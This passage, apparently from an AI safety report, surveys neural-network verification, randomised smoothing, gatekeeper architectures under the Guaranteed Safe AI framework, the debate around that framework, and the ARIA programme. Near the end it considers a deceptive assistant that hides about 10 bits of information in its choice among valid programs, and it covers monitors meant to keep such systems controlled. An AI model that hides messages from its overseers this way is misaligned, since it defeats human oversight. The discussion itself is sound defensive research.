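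Searching for failures can be far more efficient than waiting for them to occur. One confirmed failure refutes the claim that a policy never fails, however unusual the input. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because it may have missed the inputs that cause failures. Jones and colleagues note that a search can also find failures too rare ever to occur in use.

Access to a model's internals removes a premise of the black-box theorems. Suppose a detector that reads the internals recognises a dangerous condition 90% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. If it flags 18% of a sample of real uses, the condition is present in about $(0.18 - 0.10)/0.80$, or 10%, of them. Srivastava states a theorem about estimating the total risk with such a detector, but its formula is biased. If the condition is present in 10% of uses and always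 causes harm, and nothing else does, the true risk is 10%, but the formula gives about 1.2% however large the sample. The simpler estimate of how often the condition occurs is sound if someone has measured the detector's error rates on cases like those in use.

Developers can also use what they know about the training process to choose which tests to run. Anyone who knew that the coin was in the same place in all of CoinRun's training levels had good reason to test the policy with the coin elsewhere, and a few such tests would have revealed the problem.

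## Can a trained network be verified directly?

A test covers one input at a time. A developer who has the weights can instead try to prove that the network behaves acceptably on every input in some region, even if there are infinitely many. Programs called verifiers attempt this, given a network with fixed weights, a set of inputs, and a condition on the outputs. For an image classifier, the set might contain every image that differs from a given photo by at most one brightness level at each pixel, and the condition might be that the classifier's answer stays the same. The verifier finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

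A proof of this kind is a worst-case guarantee, so it still holds if some of the inputs it covers become more common. But it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the region, and the developer needs a new proof after any update to the weights.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2),$$

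and the output is $y = h_1 + h_2$. (The function $\max(0,z)$, known as ReLU, is the most common non-linear step in the networks that verifiers handle.) Suppose the output must never exceed 2.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, pushes ranges through the network layer by layer. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 2, and $y$ lies between 0 and 4. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The actual maximum of $y$ is 2. The method overestimates it because it bounds $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately, which allows both to equal 2 at once, even though $h_1 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$ and $h_2 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$.

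Linear bound propagation keeps track of the inputs. Between −2 and 2, the graph of $\max(0,z)$ never rises above the straight line $(z+2)/2$. Using this line for both neurons gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1+x_2+2}{2} + \frac{x_1-x_2+2}{2} \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. That is still above 2.5, so the verifier cannot prove the network safe, even though it is. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" through overestimation but work well in practice.

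### Splitting into cases

Branch-and-bound divides the problem wherever the bound is too loose. Each neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its sum. Once the verifier fixes which, it no longer has to approximate:

- If both are on, $y = 2x_1 \le 2$.
- If only the first is on, $y = x_1 + x_2 \le 2$.
- If only the second is on, $y = x_1 - x_2 \le 2$.
- If both are off, $y = 0$.

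The output therefore never exceeds 2, and the property holds.

Constraint solvers reach the same answer by a different method. For a neuron with sum $z$ between −2 and 2, they add a variable $d$ that is either 0 or 1 and require $h \ge 0$, $h \ge z$, $h \le 2d$ and $h \le z + 2(1-d)$. These conditions make $h = z$ when $d = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $d = 0$. The solver then searches for inputs and values of $d$ that make $y$ greater than 2.5. If it can show that none exist, it has proved the property.

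With $n$ undecided neurons there can be $2^n$ cases, which is 4 for two neurons and about $10^{15}$ for fifty. Good verifiers avoid checking most of them, because a linear bound often settles a case while many neurons are still undecided. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, works this way. It propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor, adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, and uses the constraints from each split when it recomputes them (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

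Any verifier will probably be slow on some networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that turns 3-SAT logic problems into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half checks that every input is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

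### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids this search by changing the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the input, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer under this noise and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee that the answer stays the same for every input within a distance

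$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two inverse values are 2.33 and −2.33, so $R$ is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case for a move of length $r$, in which the boundary of the region with answer A is flat and the move goes straight towards it. Let $a = \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ and $b = \Phi^{-1}(p_B)$. The probability of A then falls to $\Phi(a - r/\sigma)$, and that of the runner-up rises to at most $\Phi(b + r/\sigma)$. These two values are equal when $r = R$.

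The certificate is statistical, because the developer has to estimate the probabilities from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the rule of three puts $p_A$ above 0.997 with 95% confidence. With $p_B$ set to $1 - p_A$, the radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ is about 1.37. Using 100,000 copies, a hundred times as many, increases it by less than half, to about 2.0. The time that certification and prediction take is the method's main weakness, according to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024). Accuracy also suffers, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

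The method scales to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Cohen and colleagues' classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% there at a radius of 0.5, when no other certified defence worked on ImageNet. But that radius covers only small changes. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over an image with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, moves each value by about a third of one brightness level. A forty-step database migration differs from a chat question by much more than a small perturbation, so no radius of this kind would extend a guarantee about the company's assistant from one to the other.

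### Certificates for learned controllers

The methods above analyse one pass through a network. A controller acts again and again, and each action changes its next input. To prove something about the whole run, engineers look for a certificate, a mathematical object that anyone can check independently and whose validity implies the property. Let $x$ be the state of the system, $\pi(x)$ the controller's action, and $f(x,\pi(x))$ the next state. Three kinds of certificate are common:

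- **A Lyapunov function** $V$ shows that the system settles at a target. $V$ must be zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and $V(f(x,\pi(x))) < V(x)$ must hold at every other state in a region of the form $V(x) < c$.
- **A barrier function** $B$ shows that the system never becomes unsafe. $B$ must be at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every unsafe state, and whenever $B(x) \le 0$, the same must hold at the next state.
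- **A supermartingale** does this for random systems. Here $V$ is never negative, it is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and from every safe state its expected next value is no higher than its current value. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most $V$ at the start.

If a supermartingale starts at 0.01, the chance of an accident is at most 1% however long the run lasts. This bound is much stronger than a limit on the failure rate per step.

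The proof applies to the real system only if $f$ describes that system accurately enough. Let $x$ be a drone's deviation from its planned height, and let the controller choose $u = -0.5x$. If $f$ gives the next deviation as $x + u$, the deviation halves at every step, and $V = x^2$ is a valid Lyapunov function. Suppose the real motors respond five times as strongly as the model assumes. The next deviation is then $x - 2.5x = -1.5x$, so the real drone swings further from its planned height at every step, even though the proof is correct for the modeled drone.

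A certificate can be a neural network. The developer trains it with the controller, joins both to a model of the dynamics, and uses a verifier to check the conditions at every state. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, where $f$ is a small network trained to approximate the real motion. The combined network has 275 parameters. In 2026 the two best tools proved 68 of the benchmark's 80 properties and refuted the other 12, while no other tool proved any. A second benchmark covers control tasks with two to six state variables, and the best tools found six of its 12 proposed certificates valid and six invalid.

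For the company's assistant, the state would include files, mailboxes and the people who read its emails, and nobody has a world model that covers all of that.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on some of the benchmarks give an idea of the range:

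| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Acceptable turn advice across ranges of flight states | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same answer when one, some or all pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer when each pixel changes by up to one brightness level | 123 | 0 | 200 |
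| Digit classifier with image generator | 342,000–855,000 | Correct answer on sheared images | 64 | 8 | 72 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | Same answer across a box around reworded sentences | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |

When researchers first posed the aircraft problems in the first row, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

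The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are roughly 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder partly because they multiply varying quantities together. These problems were also harder because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that a basic method could verify. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, a result Ladner and colleagues do not explain. The designers had also removed nearly every image with a known counterexample, so this benchmark is unlikely to expose a verifier that reports false proofs.

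Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but verifying them is still difficult. One such network classified 83.5% of small images correctly, but was provably correct on only 66.0% when each pixel could change by two brightness levels. For a similar network and changes of eight levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds.

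A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier that produces it. The organisers marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their calculations, which can flip results very close to a limit. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Building verifiers is taking less work. Two developers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, and none of its answers were marked wrong.

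The digit classifier is most relevant to distribution shift. Its designers trained a second network to generate sheared versions of an image, then asked whether the classifier correctly labels every image this network can generate within certain settings. Six tools solved all 72 problems. A verifier can therefore prove good behaviour under a shift that the developer can describe in advance, provided the generator represents the shift accurately. The method does not cover unforeseen shifts, because nobody can build a generator for them beforehand.

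### Language models

The two sentence filters are the closest in the competition to the company's problem. One recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical questions. An existing language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, the benchmark reduces the list to 30 numbers, and the filter classifies the result. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning and found the smallest box containing all their lists. The verifier checks every point in that box.

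The winner refuted 61% of these properties. But a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence, so some of the counterexamples may be inputs that nobody could type. A proof also doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and it doesn't verify the much larger model that produces the numbers.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, analyses the attention head, the central component of a language model. An attention head compares a query from one token with keys from other tokens, converts the scores into weights, and outputs a weighted average. Ataei proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard when the query can vary and each token ranges over a box, even with only two tokens. The exact worst case can be computed efficiently if the query is fixed, or if each token can only be swapped for others on a list.

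For the hard case, Ataei gives an upper bound with a known accuracy. Halving the size of the perturbation roughly halves how far the output can move but cuts the bound's overestimate to about a quarter. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this bound was tighter than the one from linear bound propagation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Linear bound propagation loses accuracy because it bounds each operation separately and adds up maxima that cannot occur together, as the interval method did with $h_1$ and $h_2$.

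This is solid progress on a narrow property. The theorem limits how far one head's output can move in one direction when its inputs change slightly. It does not cover GPT-2 small (2019) as a whole or any sentence the model writes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes formal verifiers as applicable only to small networks, although it predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

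### Compact proofs

A verifier normally works on a network's weights without any explanation of what they do. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what algorithm the weights implement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network in this way could shorten the proof. They studied one-layer transformers that read $K$ numbers and output the largest.

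If there are 64 possible numbers and $K = 4$, a proof by brute force runs the network on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million. Suppose researchers find that the network attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. A proof can then check that the larger number in each of the 4,096 pairs gets enough extra attention, and that the network copies each number correctly. To cover every input, the proof must also allow for the worst effect the rest of the network could have.

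*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and computes a lower bound on accuracy. A wrong explanation can make this bound loose but not false. More faithful explanations give tighter bounds and shorter proofs, so the method can also be used to grade explanations. The paper lists two later works that use it, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

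Gross and colleagues found that understanding the network did shorten the proofs, but they also ran into a problem they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation of the network leaves out small deviations that have no pattern. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst case, where they all add up in the harmful direction, and this worst-case error grows from one part of the network to the next. This was already a problem with one layer, and frontier models have many. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of the typical case, which would no longer be proofs.

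### Why a faster verifier would not be enough

Faster search, tighter bounds and better explanations may let verifiers handle larger networks. But even if a verifier could settle any question about the company's assistant in a second, the company would still have to specify which outputs to rule out. For aircraft advice, this is a condition on five output numbers, but nobody has such a condition for "never mislead the user". Even the simpler task of defining which inputs mean the same thing is unsolved. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that there is not yet an adequate mathematical model of the space of tokens and of changes that preserve meaning.

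The company could train a second network to detect misleading answers and verify that the assistant's answers always pass it. Another VNN-COMP benchmark has this structure: one network draws a road scene with a car at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the two distances match. Even if a proof establishes that they match, both networks could be wrong about where the car appears. A learned honesty detector would be very like a reward model, and proving that the assistant's answers always pass it would not show that the detector is right.

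For a rule that is easy to state, such as the ban on writing outside the project folder, the company rarely needs a proof about the network. It can put a short conventional program between the assistant and the disk to block forbidden writes, and verify that program instead.

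## Can the proof be about the system's effects instead of the network?

The program that blocks writes outside the project folder works no matter how the assistant chooses its actions, because it only checks the file path. But most of what the company cares about depends on consequences. The harm an email does depends on what its readers do next, which a program can't determine from the text alone. To check for consequences, it also needs a model of how the environment responds.

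*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 others, sets out a framework in which developers prove that a system's actions have acceptable effects according to a world model. They don't have to prove anything about the network's weights, so the network can remain a black box.

### The definition and its levels

A system counts as guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative guarantee that meets three conditions:

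- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.
- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. It may give a proof, a limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges as computation increases.
- The world model covers every future effect of the system that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution.

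In the formal version, a policy $\pi$ chooses actions based on everything it has observed and done so far. For each state and action, the world model $m$ gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification $\psi$ assigns a number $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. For a power grid, this number might be the probability that the voltage stays within its limits for a day, and the operator might require at least 0.9999.

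The model gives a set of distributions because the probabilities of some outcomes are unknown. An engineer may know only that a town will draw between 2 and 6 megawatts this evening. The proof must then hold for every pattern of demand in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way, because it is probably not possible to build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable.

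They also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: learned causal models, tested against human-made ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: formally verified abstractions of physical laws; 5: none needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
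| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic with neural networks standing for human concepts; 5: parts that AI writes and people audit | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive properties; 7: everything people might want in any context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: none; 1–3: tests, from improvised to randomised | 4–5: automated search for failures; 6–7: search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 8: search with known coverage after a finite time; 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

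Only verifiers at level 8 or above give strong guarantees. The company with the assistant, which relies on raters and standard tests, is at roughly level 0 for its world model, 1 for its specification and 2 for its verifier.

### A power-grid controller behind a gatekeeper

Power grids suit the framework because engineers understand them well and mistakes are expensive. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2024). Learned controllers could coordinate many small devices, but the University of Oxford's *Sageflex* project reports that system operators don't adopt them because they lack safety guarantees.

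*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and Smolka, 2022) presents a solution for a microgrid, a small local power grid. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning normally runs the grid. A simpler backup controller, which engineers have proved safe, takes over when the network's actions might become unsafe.

A simplified version shows how such a guarantee works. Let $x$ be the voltage's deviation from normal, in percent. The specification requires $x$ to stay between −5 and 5. Every minute a controller makes an adjustment $u$, and the world model is

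$$x_{\text{next}} = x + u + w, \qquad |w| \le 1,$$

where $w$ stands for unpredictable changes in demand and sunshine. The backup controller moves the voltage up to 2 points towards normal.

1. Engineers first prove that the backup is safe. From a deviation of 5, it brings the voltage to 3, and $w$ can push it back to at most 4. Smaller deviations also end at 4 or less, so under the backup the voltage never leaves the permitted range.
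2. In operation, the neural network proposes an adjustment together with a certificate, which here is just the inequality $|x+u| + 1 \le 5$.
3. A short conventional program, the gatekeeper, checks the inequality. If it holds, the adjustment goes ahead. Otherwise the backup acts.

Suppose the deviation is 3. A proposal of +0.5 passes, since $3.5 + 1 = 4.5$. A proposal of +1.5 fails, since $4.5 + 1 = 5.5$, so the backup acts instead and brings the deviation to between 0 and 2. Either way, the next state is within the limits, so the same argument applies to every minute after that and the voltage stays within its limits.

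This proof doesn't rely on any property of the neural network, so it would hold even if an attacker chose the proposals. Damare and colleagues report that their design kept the system safe under adversarial attacks on the neural controller. In situations unlike its training, the network may waste money, but it can't push the voltage out of range as long as the world model is right.

### World-model error

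Suppose the engineers based the limit $|w| \le 1$ on a year of measurements, and then households install solar panels, so that a passing cloud can shift the voltage by 2 points. The gatekeeper still approves adjustments that take the deviation to 4, and a cloud can now push it to 6. As with the drone, the proof is correct but relies on a world model that is wrong. Safety now depends on the world model's accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, and no longer on the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

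According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With one step a minute and $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 100,000, this lower bound is 98.6% for a day but 0.5% for a year. To guarantee 99% for a year, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 1 in 52 million. By the rule of three, establishing this from observation alone would take about 300 years of data without an error, and the grid would not stay the same for that long.

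Optimisation can make matters worse, as it does with reward models. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a surge of 2 points happens once in 100,000 minutes, independently of the deviation. An operator who lets the deviation rise above 3 in only 1% of minutes would break the limit about once in 19 years. A policy that has learned to save money by always running above 3 would break it about once every 70 days.

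The microgrid's design can justify the limit on $w$ better than past data can. If all the connected equipment can shift the voltage by at most 1 point even when everything switches at once, the limit holds until someone connects more. The engineers could also assume a wider range. With $|w| \le 2$, the gatekeeper has to block anything that takes the deviation above 3, so the network has less room to save money. With $|w| \le 3$, the guarantee fails because surges can exceed the 2 points a minute that the equipment can correct.

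A runtime monitor adds some protection by comparing each observation with the model's predictions and switching to the backup if they disagree. This works if the first large surge comes while the deviation is small, but if the deviation is already 4, the monitor detects the error only after the voltage has reached 6. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating the prediction error during use and correcting the safety calculation for it. This correction also depends on observing errors before they do harm.

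More complex systems need bigger world models, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write these as programs. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested first attempts at this. Of 135 models of games, 134 passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 exactly matched the reference model. The language models often added structure that the game didn't have. In open-ended situations, most of them left out necessary structure, and a correct planner can't make up for a stakeholder missing from the model. The benchmark is small, and human review might catch many of these errors, but the results show that passing automatic checks is poor evidence that a world model is right.

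*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) instead proposes that agents learn a predictive model and build a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can analyse. It cites work in which the abstraction's error can be measured. That would help with $\varepsilon$, although an error measured in familiar situations may be larger in unfamiliar ones.

### Critics and defenders

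Andrew Dickson, a critic of the framework, argues that any proof will be about a severely simplified model, not the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in its onboard software, but nobody proved that it would land safely.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by framework co-author Nora Ammann, accepts that the guarantees are about a model. But a model can be inexact and still true. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. The model only has to be sound, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen.

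This is a good answer for the microgrid, where the physical equipment limits what can happen. But soundness is a claim about the world, which no proof inside the model can establish. In one of Ammann's examples, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the rubber on the bat. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but Ammann notes that it had no certified error bound.

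Dickson also objects that a proof needs complete data about the starting state, which nobody can collect for something like a human body. Ammann's reply on this point is convincing, because a model that works with ranges needs only ranges as input. If the microgrid's voltmeter is accurate to within half a point, the gatekeeper can require a predicted deviation of at most 3.5 instead of 4. The voltmeter's accuracy then becomes another premise of the proof, one that an engineer can test.

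Dickson's third objection is that no physical system today comes with the kind of proof that the framework promises, although such proofs would be very valuable. The defenders offer some partial precedents. Ammann mentions aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles as current or near-future applications. In the discussion below Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, another of the framework's authors, adds that chip designers follow design rules that give strong guarantees about how their chips behave. But people designed all these systems to be predictable, and the guarantees depend on the accuracy of models. Dickson's objection still stands for open environments, and Ammann mostly agrees. Ammann describes the framework as poorly suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, and considers safety too hard to specify formally for chatbots, so by the defenders' own account the framework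 doesn't cover an assistant that writes emails.

Dickson expects guarantees to hold at best over short periods. Ammann points out that this need not matter if a verified backup exists, because the gatekeeper then has to check only a step or two ahead. One step was enough on the microgrid. The company's assistant has no such backup for many of its actions, because no controller can take back an email once someone has read it.

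In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework hasn't solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that effort working out directly what could go wrong and why, and also dismisses proofs about the weights of large models as completely intractable. Ammann largely agrees about the weights, but replies that the framework doesn't need such proofs.

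The defenders have two answers to the charge that they have only moved the problem. First, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit so that others can inspect them. Second, they argue that the world model may be much simpler than the policy. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write down how a strong chess program chooses its moves. In cases like chess or the microgrid, moving the problem is progress, because an engineer can check one equation but not millions of weights. It helps much less when the model has to predict how people will respond to an email, since that model might be as complex as the assistant.

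*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also argues that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because a dangerous system only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, whereas a safety proof needs a model that is right about every plan the gatekeeper might approve. The dangerous system's knowledge could also be in a form that no person can audit.

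The two sides disagree most sharply about synthetic DNA. Hatfield-Dodds reads a proposal by Max Tegmark and Omohundro as requiring machines to prove each sequence safe for humans, and estimates that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro says they meant only that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else. That is feasible, but the proof would establish only that the machine follows the list, and safety would depend on the board's judgement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro also co-wrote, describes a more ambitious system that verifies whether the risk from a given sequence is below a set limit, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection does apply to that system.

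As a cautious shortcut, Ammann suggests rejecting any virus with a protein that could help it enter a human cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it wouldn't cover a sequence that codes for a toxin. Ammann concedes that the wider defence built on it is beyond current capabilities.

A further comment below the reply is apparently by Hatfield-Dodds, who calls the agenda "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration project. The commenter objects that advocates discuss closed domains when arguing that the framework is feasible, but powerful general AI when arguing that it is necessary. That criticism seems fair. The commenter also argues that a real guarantee would make runtime monitoring pointless, which is less convincing. The proof shows what follows from the world model, while the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong, so a conditional guarantee needs both.

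### What happened to the ARIA programme

Safeguarded AI, an ARIA programme that Dalrymple directed, was meant to be the largest test of these ideas. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

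In November 2025, the programme cancelled the phase in which dedicated teams were to develop specialised machine learning for this work. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and that he would probably have selected no team.

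In May 2026 Ammann, by then the programme's director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA has moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning to open-source tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. Ammann also thinks timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier American programme, HACMS, had shown that software with formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control.

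ARIA gives two reasons for changing its plan, and neither is a technical failure of gatekeepers, so the change doesn't refute the framework. The thesis still includes physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup. But the programme is starting with software, where even the critics expected formal methods to work, and the hardest question, about world models for open environments, is still untested.

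### Verifying what an AI writes

Verifying what an AI system produces is far easier than verifying the system itself, because it means checking one finished object rather than proving how the system will behave on new inputs. Suppose the company asks the assistant for a program that migrates a database, and a proof that the program copies every record exactly once from any database in the old format. Finding the proof may take a long search, but checking it is mechanical. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code.

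If the task is beyond the assistant's ability, or the assistant is trying to deceive the company, the worst it can do to the checker is submit a false proof, which the checker rejects. A valid proof covers every database in the old format, including ones unlike anything in the assistant's training, so distribution shift in the assistant doesn't weaken the guarantee. The proof applies only to this program, so the next program needs its own.

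The specification can still be incomplete. A migration program might copy every record correctly but also make the new table readable by everyone in the company. If the specification doesn't mention permissions, the proof is still valid. Ammann expects incomplete specifications to become the main concern as AI agents produce more proofs, because trust will then depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully.

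A deceptive assistant could also hide information in its choice among valid programs. If 1,024 programs meet the specification, the choice can carry 10 bits. Ammann's earlier reply proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the assistant can only give the correct answer or decline. That may suit some mathematical problems, but a specification rarely has only one valid program, since renaming a variable produces a different one. A weaker option is to limit how much information the choice can carry.

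Proof checkers could also improve training. Dalrymple points out that a checker is much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover all cases. A checker could therefore replace the learned reward model for tasks with a formal specification. Optimisation could then exploit only gaps in the specification.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, makes a similar distinction. It lists proofs about AI-written code, and about the software that surrounds or contains an AI system, among the promising methods. But it concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems themselves behave.

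Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Developers will keep using learned systems wherever those work better than explicit programs. People can also easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Omohundro proposes that powerful AI accept only formal problems and return solutions with proofs. But if the solution is an action in the world, its proof again needs a world model. The company can demand a proof for the migration program, but not for the email explaining the migration to its customers.

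## Can a learner be guaranteed to act cautiously in unfamiliar situations?

The company can't prove that an email to its customers will do no harm, but the assistant can hold the email back and ask someone first. This suggests a more modest goal than proving that the assistant is right everywhere. The company could try to prove that in every situation the assistant either acts acceptably or does something cautious, such as declining, asking a person, or switching to a safe fallback.

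The main argument for this change of aim is that the training data sometimes don't contain the answer. Benjamin Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an otherwise empty worktop and then finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot's training data fit all three, so a better learning algorithm wouldn't help. The robot has to get the missing information from another source or leave the vase alone. The training data in CoinRun were ambiguous in the same way about whether the goal was the coin or the wall.

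An assistant that never acts would satisfy the new guarantee. A useful theorem therefore has to limit errors in every situation and also limit refusals in familiar ones.

### Answering only where the data settle the question

Suppose log files may be deleted once they reach a certain age, but nobody has told the assistant what that age is. In its 1,000 labelled examples, the oldest protected file was 29 days old and the youngest deletable one was 31. The assistant can then delete any file that is at least 31 days old, keep any that is at most 29 days old, and ask about the rest. If there is a fixed cutoff, it never makes a mistake, even if an adversary picks the files. On files drawn from the same distribution as the examples, it has to ask about roughly 0.2% of them, because with $n$ examples the gap around the cutoff contains on average about $2/n$ of the distribution.

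Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea in 2020 to any class of rules with a finite VC dimension $d$ (a measure of how flexible the class is). Their learner gets $n$ labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which can come from anywhere. It works like this:

1. Fit a rule $h$ to the training data.
2. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with $h$ on nearly all the training data but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
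3. Refuse to answer the test inputs on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rival is left.

The correct rule is itself a possible rival, so if $h$ were wrong on many of the remaining test inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it there and the search would have continued. Every rival agrees with $h$ on nearly all the training data, so the learner refuses few familiar inputs. The share of test inputs the learner gets wrong and the share of familiar inputs it refuses are each at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

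This avoids the impossibility results for distribution shift because the learner is allowed to refuse. In the deletion example, the rules "acceptable if requested" and "acceptable if temporary" agree throughout training but disagree in the new job, so the learner would refuse exactly the requests that its training did not settle.

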